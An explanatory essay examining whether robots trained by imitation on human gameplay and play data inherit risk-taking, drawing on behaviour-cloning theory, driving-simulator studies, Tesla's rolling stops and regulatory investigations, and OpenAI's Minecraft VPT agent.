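# How robots can inherit risk-taking from human gameplay and play data

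## How a copying robot can learn a player's risks

Imitation learning methods train robots to copy recorded behaviour, usually a person's. Training produces a *policy*, a model that turns what the robot observes (camera images, joint positions, perhaps an instruction) into its next action. Engineers collect many of the recordings, called *demonstrations*, by *teleoperation*, in which a person controls the robot with a headset, a game controller or a second robot arm while a computer logs the camera images alongside the person's commands.

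Demonstrations are popular because the alternatives are difficult. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), specifying the right action for every possible situation can be intractable, and letting a robot explore by trial and error can be costly or unsafe. But robot demonstrations are scarce. In *How to Train Your Robot*, Potter (2026) points out that robotics has nothing like the stock of public text used to train language models, and teleoperation ties up a real robot and a person to steer it.

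Recordings of people playing help to fill the gap. *Gameplay data* are recordings of people playing video games, with or without their button presses. *Play data* are recordings of people steering a robot with no assigned task. Gameplay data are especially easy to collect. *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning* (Pearce and Zhu, 2021) describes an agent trained to play the shooting game Counter-Strike. Pearce and Zhu gathered 95 hours of other people's play by joining public servers as spectators, while their main hand-recorded dataset ran to 3.3 hours.

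Players crash a lot. They jump off roofs to save a few seconds and drive into walls to see what happens, because whatever they lose is restored when they restart. *Risk-taking* here means choosing an action with a higher chance or severity of harm in return for speed, reward or fun. The *stakes* are what the person or machine taking the action loses if it fails. A robot trained on recordings of this play might take the same risks even though its stakes are higher.

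### What the loss leaves out

*Behaviour cloning*, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from an observation, with no reward signal. An engineer splits the demonstrations into $M$ pairs, each with an observation $o_i$ and the action $a_i$ that the person took. For each observation, the policy $\pi_\theta$ assigns a probability to every possible action, and training adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded actions as probable as possible.

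Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gets from there to the usual formula in a few steps. Treat the pairs as independent, so that the probability of all the recorded actions together is a product. Take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. Put a minus sign in front, so that lower is better. Dividing by the number of pairs then gives the average loss:

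$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \ln \pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i)$$

That pair adds about 0.1 to the sum if the policy gave the person's action a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the probability was 0.1. Policies that output continuous movements often use the squared distance between the predicted and recorded movements instead, and the next point applies to them too.

The formula contains an observation, an action and the policy's probability for that action. It has no term for the consequences of failure. At a given probability, a recorded leap across a gap adds the same number whether a miss would have meant a ten-second wait or a broken leg. If the player missed, the fall appears only as a few more observations, each with a button press to predict.

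Reinforcement learning, the main alternative, can take consequences into account. It adjusts the policy to maximise reward, so a designer can subtract points for a collision. However, *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) cautions that conditions the reward does not measure stay unprotected.

*Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) describes how a learner can agree closely with an expert and still be unsafe. In its example, a car learns to drive near a cliff, and an expert labels the situations that the car itself reaches. Methods of this kind count every disagreement with the expert equally. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert's label is always "go straight", which is very easy to predict, so a policy that drives off the cliff at once can score well. Ross and Bagnell's remedy adds an estimate of how bad the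 later consequences of each action will be.

*DRAP* (2026), a proposal, instead gives extra weight to demonstration samples where the physics would magnify a small slip. That is closer to what a robot needs, but it measures how sensitive a moment is, and a very sensitive moment can still be harmless.

A policy can also train on a penalty that is wrong for a robot. Alongside the cloning loss, Pearce and Zhu's network learned to predict a score that awarded one point for a kill and deducted half a point for a death. The agent did not use this prediction to choose its actions. Half a point is a reasonable penalty in this version of Counter-Strike, because a dead player comes back at a random spot on the map, but it has no bearing on how heavily a robot should be penalized for falling.

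Some of the information a player acts on never reaches the policy. Pearce and Zhu cropped the health level, score and clock out of their agent's view after finding that this kind of information was not critical to its performance. A player at full health and a player about to die have different reasons for charging round a corner, but without the health level the two charges can look the same to the agent.

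### When a risk pays

Call the gain from a risky action $G$, the chance that it fails $p$ and the cost of failing $C$. On average the risk pays when

$$G > pC, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p < G/C$$

If a shortcut in a game saves 5 seconds but fails one time in ten, and failing means a 10-second wait to respawn, the expected loss is 0.1 × 10 = 1 second. That is well under the 5 seconds gained, and the shortcut would be worth taking at any failure chance below 50%.

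Now give the same shortcut to a robot, for which failing means an hour of repair. The expected loss is 0.1 × 3,600 = 360 seconds, and the risk pays only if the failure chance is below 5/3,600, or about 0.14%. That is one failure in 720 attempts. (The rule credits the 5 seconds even to a failed attempt. If a failure forfeits them, the player's threshold drops to one in three and the robot's hardly moves.)

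A robot can learn a bad risk from a player who wasn't reckless. In this example, the player made a good decision with a comfortable margin, but a robot that repeats it loses 72 times what it gains. The hour of repair assumed here is a mild case, since the calculation leaves out harm to anyone nearby.

The same mistake can also do more harm in one real place than in another. *To Do or Not to Do* (2026), a paper on the safety of policies learned from demonstrations, gives the example of a robot that spills liquid while carrying a jar. The spill is a serious hazard in an older adult's home but may matter much less in a factory, even though the carrying motion is the same in both.

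The chance of failure, $p$, also depends on who is acting. Ross and Bagnell describe an expert who takes a fast, narrow road with cliffs on either side, and a learner that would fall off it but could safely drive a longer road. Their own cost-aware method can still lead the learner onto the narrow road, because it estimates future costs as if the expert would do the rest of the driving. Skilled gamers are experts of this sort. A policy that copies a good player's jump may land it far less often than the player, who lands it 99 times in 100.

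A method that infers a player's attitude to risk from recordings of only one setting cannot reliably predict what that player would do with a robot's stakes. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2024) describes a person's attitude to risk by a utility function, a curve that gives the value the person places on each possible total reward. The paper shows that many different curves can fit the same behaviour, even if the observer knows the task and its rewards exactly. If the dynamics or the rewards then change, some of these curves give wrong predictions.

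In the shortcut example, the leap could come from a careful player who faces only a ten-second respawn or from a daredevil who would have leapt whatever the consequences. Lazzati and Metelli find that demonstrations from several environments reduce this ambiguity about a person's attitude to risk. For a robot, that means observing people when failure has serious consequences, which game recordings do not show. Behaviour cloning does not try to infer that attitude at all.

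### Three routes from play to policy

**Low stakes.** The demonstrator may accept a real chance of failure because failing has minor consequences. There is some evidence that people respond to stakes in this way. Holt and Laury, in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2005), had students choose between safer and riskier lotteries, and each student in the main comparison saw only one payment condition. Making the payments twenty times larger raised the average number of safe choices from 5.7 to 6.7 when the money was real, but only from 5.6 to 5.7 when it was imaginary. The students could only win larger or smaller amounts, though, so applying this result to the consequences of a crash is an inference.

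The finding is contested. *On the role of monetary incentives in risk preference elicitation experiments* (2023) reports no significant difference between paid and unpaid choices in a large study of students, private investors and professional investors, using four standard tasks. Some people also stay cautious in a simulator. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) fitted a model to ten people in a simulated driving game, and their styles ranged from highly risk-averse to risk-neutral. The models covered only that range, so they could not have identified anyone as risk-seeking. Taking risks is reasonable when failure has little consequence, but how much risk people then take probably depends on the game and the player.

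Teleoperators fall somewhere between gamers and workers with a hand in the machine. *From Canada to Japan* (2025) compared how people experienced controlling a nearby robot and a distant one. On a scale where 1 meant "like a video game", the distant robot scored 4.17 and the nearby one 4.88, so both felt more like robots than games. People also reported feeling somewhat safer with the distant robot, but the difference was not statistically significant. These ratings measure how control felt, and an operator who felt completely safe could still drive gently.

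**Forgiving physics.** A player may be taking no risk by the rules of the game. In Minecraft, for instance, landing in water cancels the damage from a long fall. The chance of harm, $p$, changes between the game and the world in this case, so even a very cautious player will supply dangerous examples. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies policies that learn under one set of dynamics and then run under another, and its safety mechanism lets the policy abstain from acting. Abstaining suits a robot arm over a table better than a walking robot, which could fall if it stopped mid-stride.

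**Selective recording.** The choice of which moments to record can change how often a cloned policy takes risks, because the loss is lowest when the policy's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Suppose players at a ledge jump 10 times in 100 and walk round the other 90. If they share every jump as a clip but only one walk in ten, the dataset holds 10 jumps and 9 walks. A policy that fits it well will jump about half the time, even though the players' stakes and the game's physics have not changed. Companies that train on clips people chose to share have reason to worry about this.

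Filtering by researchers can have the same effect. Pearce and Zhu's script followed whichever player was doing best on the server, and they later removed periods when the player stood still. Both choices suited their aim of collecting skilled play. Some of the stillness was presumably idling, but some may have been a player waiting for danger to pass.

*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), an entry in a robotics competition, shows fairly clearly that small choices about trimming recordings can affect a robot's behaviour. The team's 2025 policy often stopped before finishing the job, a harmless habit that the team traced to a training signal in its demonstrations. For 2026, the team cut the recordings earlier to remove that signal.

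### Crashes with other causes

A policy's *hazard rate* is how often it causes a defined unsafe event, per trial or per hour. *Inheritance* here means that the behaviour in a policy's demonstrations raises its hazard rate. A cloned policy can also crash without inheritance, because cloning has two well-known faults that cause crashes even when the demonstrator was careful.

One is compounding error. A policy makes a small mistake, which puts the robot in a position slightly unlike any in the demonstrations. It predicts less well there, makes a larger mistake and drifts further. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that this can be much worse for robots than for programs that pick from a fixed list of moves. With continuous actions, the error of a smooth, deterministic policy can grow exponentially with the task's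 length, even in a system where disturbances would die away on their own. Their simulations suggest that it helps to predict several actions at once, or to generate actions with a diffusion model, which refines random noise step by step. Another common fix, which *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes, is to run the policy, ask an expert for the right action in the situations it reaches, and retrain on the answers.

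Compounding error and inheritance can combine. The expert on the narrow road never falls. A policy that copies the choice of road drifts slightly, as cloned policies do, and on that road a slight drift is enough to make it fall. Although drift causes the falls, the extra ones count as inherited because the demonstrator chose a road with too little room for that drift.

Play may also help. Simchowitz and colleagues show that plain behaviour cloning largely avoids the problem when the expert's trajectories are spread widely enough over the possible states. People who are playing visit many odd states and sometimes recover from them, so a policy trained on play might pick up bad habits but also get better at not falling over.

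The other fault is causal confusion, in which the policy relies on a cue that accompanied the demonstrator's action without causing it. In the standard example, from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), a car's dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that can see the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recordings very well but drives badly, because on the road the light stays off until something else applies the brake. In a kitchen example from *CIVIL* (2025), the cup always stood beside a bowl during training, and the robot learned to find the bowl instead of the cup.

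Causal confusion can raise a robot's hazard rate even when the demonstrator isn't reckless. De Haan and colleagues reproduce an earlier comparison of two driving policies in the game Grand Theft Auto V. The policies had identical architectures, but only one also received the car's recent path as an input. That policy predicted held-out demonstrations better, but when driving it averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38 for the other policy, with wide variation in both figures. Someone who saw only the worse driver might have blamed a reckless demonstrator.

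### A matched test for inheritance

Watching a robot do something dangerous therefore reveals little about where the behavior came from, and finding the same stunt in its training data only suggests a link. To show inheritance, experimenters would compare two policies that differ only in whether their *pretraining*, the broad first round of training, included the gameplay or play data. Both policies would have the same architecture and get the same *fine-tuning*, a shorter round of training on data from the target robot. The experimenters would define the unsafe event in advance (such as a fall, or contact with a person above a certain force), run both policies from the same starting positions, and compare hazard rates.

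A higher rate in the policy trained on play data is evidence of inheritance. Equal rates would mean that the policy never learned the habit, that fine-tuning erased it, or that it was too weak to detect in that number of trials. A lower rate would suggest that the variety in the play data helped more than the bad examples hurt.

A matched test has to keep everything else equal, including how the two policies represent the robot's actions. Between its 2025 and 2026 entries, the *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* team's count of falls dropped from 7.2 to 4.5 on ten tasks that it reviewed in both years. The team attributes this to a new way of representing actions, which had made falls in deep squats less likely. If one policy used the new format and the other used the old one, the test result would be worthless. Task success should also be reported next to the hazard rate, because a robot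 can avoid hazards by standing still.

In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) ran experiments much like this one, but measured success rather than harm. They saved two copies of a policy at different points in one pretraining run on 65 simulated household tasks, then fine-tuned both identically. The copies had similar average success before fine-tuning, but the earlier one did better afterwards. A difference from pretraining can therefore survive identical fine-tuning, even when average scores don't reveal it beforehand. The experiments did not test whether a tendency to take risks survives in the same way.

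Comparing two policies may still not show whether the players' risk-taking caused the extra crashes. The policy whose training included gameplay could crash more often for another reason, for example because it learned visual cues from game graphics that fail in a real kitchen. Researchers could check this by training a third policy on the same amount of gameplay, but from people who avoided falls and collisions even when the game carried little or no penalty for them. If the third policy crashed as often as the first gameplay-trained one, the players' risk-taking would not be the cause.

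## Driving: risks people take in simulators and on roads, and cars that copy them

The worry about gameplay data rests partly on the assumption that people take more risks when a crash can't hurt them. Driving is a good test of this because researchers often compare how people drive in simulators and on real roads. Some cars also learn from recordings of human drivers, who break traffic rules even though a crash could kill them.

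### Simulators against real roads

Researchers hold simulators to one of two standards. *Beyond Basics*, a paper on how well simulators reproduce real vehicles, defines *absolute validity* as having no statistical difference between how people drive in the simulator and how they drive on the road. *Relative validity* is weaker and requires only that a change in conditions has a similar effect in both places. Suppose people drive sober and drunk, both in a simulator and on a road. If everyone drives faster in the simulator, but alcohol changes their speed in the same way in both places, the simulator has relative validity without absolute validity.

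Relative validity is enough for a lot of road research. An engineer choosing between two warning signs, for example, only needs to know which one slows people down more. Behaviour cloning also needs absolute validity, because a cloned policy copies the actual speeds people drove in the simulator.

A simulator can reproduce the pattern of real driving speeds but not the speeds themselves. *Evaluation of the effects of school zone signs and markings* describes a check of a simulator at the Beijing University of Technology against speeds on a real road. The two sets of speeds rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.990, but the average was about 24 km/h higher in the simulator. The paper uses this gap to explain why its own simulator drivers averaged more than the posted 30 km/h in school zones under every speed-limit design. A policy that copied these drivers would slow down for school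 zones but still exceed the limit there.

The drivers weren't necessarily taking more risks on purpose. People judge speed partly from the motion they feel, and a simulator gives them less of it, so some may not have realised how fast they were going. *Comparing Truck Driving Performance in a Simulator and Instrumented Vehicle* reports 0.48 lane departures a minute in the simulator and 0.19 on the road, but the extra departures could likewise come from carelessness or from steering that felt wrong. The cause makes little difference to a policy trained on the recordings, since the departures are in the data either way.

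Other comparisons found no such gap. In *A validation study of driving errors using a driving simulator*, Meuleners and Fraser had the same 47 licensed drivers follow a set route on the road and in a simulator. They found no statistical difference in speed at intersections, maintaining speed, or obeying traffic lights and stop signs. With only 47 drivers, the study could have missed a small difference, but it is the most direct evidence here on breaking traffic rules, and it goes against the assumption.

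In *Comparing treatment effects of oral THC on simulated and on-the-road driving performance*, drivers who had taken a placebo responded faster to speed changes by the car ahead in the simulator (2.29 seconds) than on the road (2.75 seconds). They matched those changes almost exactly in the simulator but exaggerated them by about a fifth on the road. Their position in the lane varied by about 20 cm in both settings. These figures describe reactions, so they don't show whether people left a smaller gap in the simulator.

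Knapper, Christoph and colleagues (2015), in *Comparing a driving simulator to the real road regarding distracted driving speed*, had 16 people drive one route twice in a simulator and twice on the real road, navigating with a paper map or a route guidance system. The simulator achieved relative but not absolute validity. *Simulator Validity*, a review chapter, reaches the same conclusion about simulators in general and includes risky traffic behaviour among the things they can usefully measure.

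Even a simulator that reproduces average driving behavior may not predict how individuals drive. In *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions*, thirty experienced drivers used two simulators and took a road test with an expert assessor. Their performance was consistent across the simulators but had little relationship to their errors on the road. Different kinds of error on the road were also only weakly related to each other. Anyone collecting careful gameplay for a matched test of whether robots inherit risk-taking should therefore choose players by how they play, since a clean driving record may reveal little about how carefully someone will play.

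### Charging people for mistakes

Simulators and roads differ in their stakes, but also in the view, the steering and the feel of the brakes. A better-controlled experiment would use the same simulator throughout and vary only the consequences of a mistake.

Harvey and Burnett's *The Development of Standard Protocols to Improve the Quality of Driving Simulator Research* proposes a study of 40 drivers, each promised £10 in shopping vouchers. The experimenters would tell half of them that they would lose £1 for every driving violation, judged by the standards of the UK driving test. Half of each group would also get detailed instructions about good driving, and the rest would be told only to drive naturally. The penalty would be a deception, and everyone would receive the full £10.

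Harvey and Burnett (2019) report that drivers who expected to pay for violations drove slightly slower. But nobody drove excessively fast in any condition, and the variations in payment and instructions had no significant effect on performance overall. They take this to support the view that people in simulator studies tend to drive diligently whatever the incentives.

The direction of the effect fits the assumption that stakes matter, as did the results of Holt and Laury's lotteries. Its size is harder to interpret, because losing £1 is a poor substitute for crashing, and drivers lost the money for violations whether or not they hit anything. Mortimer, Wijnands and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of 'smart' financial incentives on driving behaviour of novice drivers*, note that financial incentives can improve driving but that attempts to make small ones more effective had been disappointing,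 so a larger penalty might have had more effect.

Payment can also affect how hard people try. *Driver performance, rewards and motivation* (2012) assigned 36 people to no payment, a low payment or a medium payment, and gave them easy and difficult drives in a simulator. The unpaid drivers performed worse and felt more time pressure. Their worse driving doesn't necessarily mean they chose to take more risks, because bored participants may be less attentive.

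Together these experiments support a modest version of the assumption. Some people drive faster or less precisely when nothing is at stake, but many drive much as they would on the road. The experiments probably understate the risks gamers take, because the participants knew that researchers were assessing them. Nobody assesses a person playing a driving game at home, and the game may award points for speed.

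### A rolling stop that engineers programmed

People also break rules on real roads, where the consequences can be serious. A common example is the *rolling stop*, in which a driver slows down at a stop sign without fully stopping. Tesla's cars have made rolling stops at two stages of the company's software, but only the later stage is relevant to how robots inherit risk-taking from people.

The earlier case led to a recall. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) describes a feature that the company released in October 2020 to a limited group testing Full Self-Driving (FSD), its driver-assistance system. The feature let a car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) if it met seven conditions:

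1. The feature was on in the car's settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. The car was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. The system detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. Visibility was good enough on the approach.
7. Every road entering the intersection had a limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. Tesla met the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), twice in January 2022 and then decided to disable the feature. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles. Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries caused by the feature.

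Engineers wrote this behaviour on purpose, so it isn't evidence that a car inherited anything. It is still a useful comparison, because the list gives the conditions under which Tesla thought a rolling stop was acceptable. A person who rolls through an empty intersection is probably checking for many of the same things. A policy trained on recordings of such drivers has to infer those conditions from examples, and causal confusion could make it rely on the wrong cue.

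### A rolling stop that a network learned

Tesla's release notes for version 12 of FSD, quoted by Teslarati, describe its city driving as a single end-to-end neural network that was trained on millions of video clips and replaced more than 300,000 lines of code. "End-to-end" means that the network turns camera images directly into driving commands. As described, this resembles behaviour cloning, although Tesla may combine it with other kinds of training.

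Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, showed the system on a livestream in August 2023, with Ashok Elluswamy, the head of its software team, in the car. Kothari (2023) recounts the drive in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*. Musk said the system had no line of code for stopping at stop signs. At one intersection the car slowed, rolled over the painted line and carried on. Elluswamy said that, according to data Tesla had analysed, only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs. Musk said Tesla had specially trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted.

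The 0.5% figure is a remark from a livestream, and it must depend heavily on what counts as stopping. If it is roughly right, a million clips of people at stop signs would contain about 5,000 full stops. A policy that fitted those clips well, without any correction, would stop fully at only about one sign in 200.

Changing those odds takes a lot of reweighting. Suppose that nothing in the images helps to predict who will stop, and let $w$ be the weight of each full stop relative to a rolling one. The policy then learns to stop with probability

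$$P(\text{full stop}) = \frac{0.005\,w}{0.005\,w + 0.995}$$

Each full stop has to count 199 times as much as a rolling one to make the car stop fully half the time, and about 19,700 times as much to make it do so 99% of the time. Discarding rolling stops would have the same effect, but Tesla would lose nearly all of its stop-sign clips.

Tesla was already choosing its clips by quality, but that may not have helped much with stop signs. Greenspun (2023) quotes Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, in which Shroff, a member of the Tesla team, explains that "we only use data from humans when they handled a situation well". Human labellers graded the videos, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". Passengers like a smooth ride, so a labeller following that instruction could easily give top marks to a driver who rolled gently through a stop sign without halting.

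The rolling stop on the livestream is the strongest hint of inheritance in the driving evidence. The car did what most of Tesla's drivers apparently do, though no written rule made it do so. If that version already included the special training, the training hadn't fully removed the habit. But this was one stop sign on one drive, and there was no second network trained on lawful stops for comparison. On the same drive, Musk had to intervene when the car nearly ran a red light, which is much less likely to be a habit it picked up from well-graded drivers.

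It was unclear at the time whether copying this habit was dangerous. Teslarati, citing Isaacson, reported that US safety officials were studying whether self-driving cars should be allowed to imitate human behaviour that does not strictly follow traffic rules, such as creeping at stop signs.

### What regulators found in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using Full Self Driving (FSD), which covers an estimated 2.9 million vehicles. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most of the reports involve cars entering an intersection against a red light or moving into a lane of oncoming traffic. The investigation covers several versions of FSD, and many of the incidents are allegations from complaints.

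Copying is a poor explanation for some of the red-light cases. In six crash reports, a car using FSD entered an intersection on a red light and collided with other vehicles, and at least some of the cars appeared to have stopped completely first. A person who stops at a red light and then sets off too early has probably misread something. Several incidents also happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a problem with how the system handled that location. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since taken action there.

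The regulator has asked Tesla for information that could help separate the two explanations. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter sent in December, cites 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. For each crash, it asks how the car classified the traffic signal and what the car planned to do next. If the car classified a red light as green, the fault is probably in perception. If it recognised the red light and planned to drive through, a copied habit becomes more plausible. However, none of the letter's eleven numbered requests mentions Tesla's training recordings. The investigation was still open in March 2026, according to Electrek.

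Speeding looks more like something a car would learn from people. In October 2026 NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists three videos as supporting evidence and records no crashes. The agency has not yet decided whether to grant the petition.

Johanna.be, a road safety group in Belgium, has published more detailed tests. *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026) reports that FSD averaged 44 km/h in 55% of the 30 km/h zones the group tested. But FSD also displayed the wrong limit in 90% of the zones, and that may be why it was speeding. This could be checked by looking only at zones where the car displayed the right limit. If it still drove at 44 km/h there, copying human drivers would be a better explanation.

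Other serious crashes provide even less evidence about copying. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reports a fatal crash in New Jersey. Tesla's data confirm that driver assistance was on, but it is unclear whether it was FSD or Autopilot, so the crash can't be attributed to the network trained on human driving. A separate NHTSA investigation of nine crashes, one of them fatal, concerns how FSD performs in poor visibility.

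Turning these counts into a hazard rate requires a figure such as the number of miles driven with FSD engaged, which NHTSA asked Tesla for in its letter. In June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) cited a Reuters investigation in complaining to the agency that Tesla's safety claims rested on weak analysis and that federal data had gaps. Even a reliable rate would not establish the cause unless Tesla also ran a matched test, training one network with the rolling stops and another without them.

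### From roads to games

Road recordings probably contain milder risks than game recordings do, because even a driver who rolls through stop signs doesn't want to die. Tesla's clips presumably include many rolling stops and very few deliberate crashes. If a network can learn to take small risks from people with a lot to lose, it could learn to take much larger ones from gameplay.

Risky habits may also be harder for a robot to pick up from gameplay than for a car to pick up from human driving. Tesla's network drives the same kind of car, on the same kind of road, as the people it learned from. A gamer's habit would have to carry over to a different body, camera and physics, and often persist through fine-tuning on robot data. A car that copies drivers who roll through stop signs is therefore weak evidence that a robot would copy a gamer who leaps off ledges.

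Of Tesla's difficulties, the one most likely to recur with gameplay data is choosing good examples. When nearly everyone in a dataset takes the same risk, grading the recordings for general skill can leave that risk in place. Tesla could at least use traffic law to decide which drivers to copy at a stop sign, but someone sorting Minecraft videos has no equivalent rule for how a player should climb down a cliff.

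## Minecraft: an agent trained on online gameplay video

Minecraft is a game in which players dig, build and fight monsters in a world made of one-metre blocks. In 2022 the AI company OpenAI trained a policy on about 70,000 hours of footage that fans had posted online, as Baker, Akkaya and colleagues describe in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*. OpenAI had no rule about how carefully the people in the videos should play, so the results give some idea of what a policy picks up from ordinary players.

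### Labelling videos that don't show the controls

A video shows what happened on screen but usually not which keys the player pressed, and behaviour cloning needs both. OpenAI paid contractors to play a modified version of Minecraft that logged their key presses and mouse movements. It used these recordings to train an *inverse dynamics model*, which infers an action from the video before and after it. Inferring an action this way is much easier than predicting what a player is about to do. If a player stands at the edge of a gap in one frame and is in the air above it in the next few, the player probably pressed the jump key.

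The inverse dynamics model then labelled the online videos, and the team trained a policy on them by behaviour cloning. (Later projects train one inverse dynamics model for many games.) The team then fine-tuned the policy in several ways.

| Stage | Training data | Parameters | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse dynamics model | 1,962 hours of contractors' play | 0.5 billion | Identified 90.6% of key presses correctly |
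| Behaviour cloning | About 70,000 hours of online video | 0.5 billion | Made 0.19 crafting tables an hour (contractors made 5.44) |
| Fine-tuning on the start of games | About 3,000 hours of the same video | 0.5 billion | Made 2.5 times as many crafting tables as the cloned policy |
| Fine-tuning on house-building | About 420 hours of contractors' play | 0.5 billion | Made 213 times as many crafting tables as the cloned policy, and some stone tools |
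| Reinforcement learning, after cloning and early-game fine-tuning | About 1.3 million ten-minute episodes | 248 million | Made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |

A crafting table is an early step towards better tools, and a diamond pickaxe comes near the end of a long series of steps. Human players who were trying to make the pickaxe succeeded in 12% of episodes. Reinforcement learning from a randomly initialised policy earned almost no reward, so it needed the cloned behaviour as a starting point.

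The team searched for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and found about 270,000 hours of video. A classifier cut this to 70,000 by keeping clips from survival mode that had no logos or webcam pictures over the game. Players in survival mode have limited health and must gather their own materials, so they had something to lose. But the classifier judged only how a frame looked, so it would not have screened out reckless play such as leaping off a cliff.

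The team also deleted frames in which the player pressed nothing and left the mouse still. People were idle in this way about 35% of the time, but early cloned policies were often idle more than 95% of the time, and deleting the frames fixed this. Like the motionless periods that Pearce and Zhu removed, some of these frames may have shown careful waiting, so the filter may have removed some caution.

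### What Minecraft makes cheap

OpenAI measured progress mainly by the items its agents collected. Evidence about behaviour that would be harmful outside the game comes mostly from short descriptions of what the agents did.

| Behaviour | Cost to a Minecraft player | Did the cloned policy do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dying | Drops carried items and respawns near the start | The agent can drown, fall to its death or be killed by monsters, but how often it took fatal risks is unknown |
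| Attacking animals | A few seconds, in return for food | Reported: it hunted wild animals |
| Breaking blocks | Time and wear on tools | Reported: it chopped down trees and dug up dirt, gravel and sand |
| Taking things from villages | Very little | Reported: it collected rare items from village chests |
| Falling | Some health, which can grow back | Inference: it climbed pillars, but the paper does not report it jumping off things |

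The agent climbs by *pillar jumping*, in which the player jumps, places a block underneath while in the air, lands on it and repeats. Baker and colleagues present this as a skill, which it is in Minecraft, but a robot that tried to climb on objects as it dropped them would probably fall over.

Dying in Minecraft sets a player back so little that an agent can die constantly and still succeed. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four agents that defeated the game's final boss in 27 hours and 14 minutes while dying 605 times, or about once every 11 minutes per agent. The agents also recovered one another's items, which made each death even less of a setback. They wrote programs to control their players and did not clone human video, so their deaths aren't evidence that agents inherit risk-taking from people, but the deaths do show that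 a success rate can be a poor measure of a hazard rate.

Other researchers count attacking an animal as a success. *Open World Multi Task Control* (2023) analyses successful runs of Minecraft tasks that include "combat cow" and "combat sheep". These tasks are reasonable in a game where players need food, but a policy that scores well on them is good at attacking livestock, which a farm robot should never do.

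Some of the danger comes from the game's physics. A Minecraft player has 20 health points, and a fall removes roughly one point for every block beyond the first three. A ten-metre drop takes away about 7 points, so a player at full health always survives it. A robot would hit the ground at about 14 metres per second, or 50 km/h, after the same drop. A policy trained on a recording of a player taking that drop would learn that walking off a ten-metre ledge is a normal way to get down.

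Most Minecraft blocks also stay in place when a player removes their support. A player can cut away the bottom of a tree trunk and leave the rest hanging in the air, or dig through the base of a wall with no risk of collapse. As with landing in water, these habits will appear even in recordings of careful players.

VPT's policies output key presses and mouse movements, so a robot couldn't run them directly, and OpenAI tested them only in Minecraft. These results therefore don't show that a robot would walk off a ledge. A robot could still inherit a choice that doesn't depend on the controls, such as which route to take down a hill.

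### How fine-tuning can keep old habits

Baker and colleagues saw the VPT policy raid villages and hunt animals more often after they fine-tuned it on the house-building recordings. OpenAI had asked the contractors to build a basic house, and some may have looted villages or hunted along the way. The policy may also have become more capable and reached more villages. The paper gives no counts for either behaviour, so it is hard to tell what caused the increase.

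The reinforcement learning stage included a feature to preserve what the policy had learned from people. Without it, the policy could lose a skill before that skill had earned any reward. For example, the videos showed people smelting iron, but an agent must first collect wood, stone and ore. By the time it had learned to do that, training might have erased what it knew about furnaces.

The team therefore added a penalty for drifting away from a frozen copy of the policy. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the frozen copy and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, then for an observation $o$ the penalty is

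$$\rho \sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid o)\,\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid o)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid o)}$$

where the sum runs over the possible actions $a$, and $\rho$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the reward.

Suppose the old policy jumps off a ledge half the time and walks round it the other half. If reinforcement learning cuts the chance of jumping to 10%, the sum comes to 0.51. At 1% it is 1.61, and it grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. The policy can make the jump rarer if the reward favours that, but eliminating the jump would incur a very large penalty.

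OpenAI weakened the penalty during training by starting $\rho$ at 0.2 and multiplying it by 0.9995 after each of roughly 4,000 rounds, which would leave it at about 0.027. By the end, the reward could change the policy much more easily, but only where the reward favoured one action over another. Where several actions seemed equally good, the team wanted the agent to act like the pretrained policy instead of choosing at random.

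This matters for safety because the reward covered only items on the way to a diamond pickaxe. Dying could reduce the reward, since the agent dropped its items and lost time. Hitting a villager's cow had no direct effect on the reward, so if the old policy had that habit, the drift penalty would tend to preserve it.

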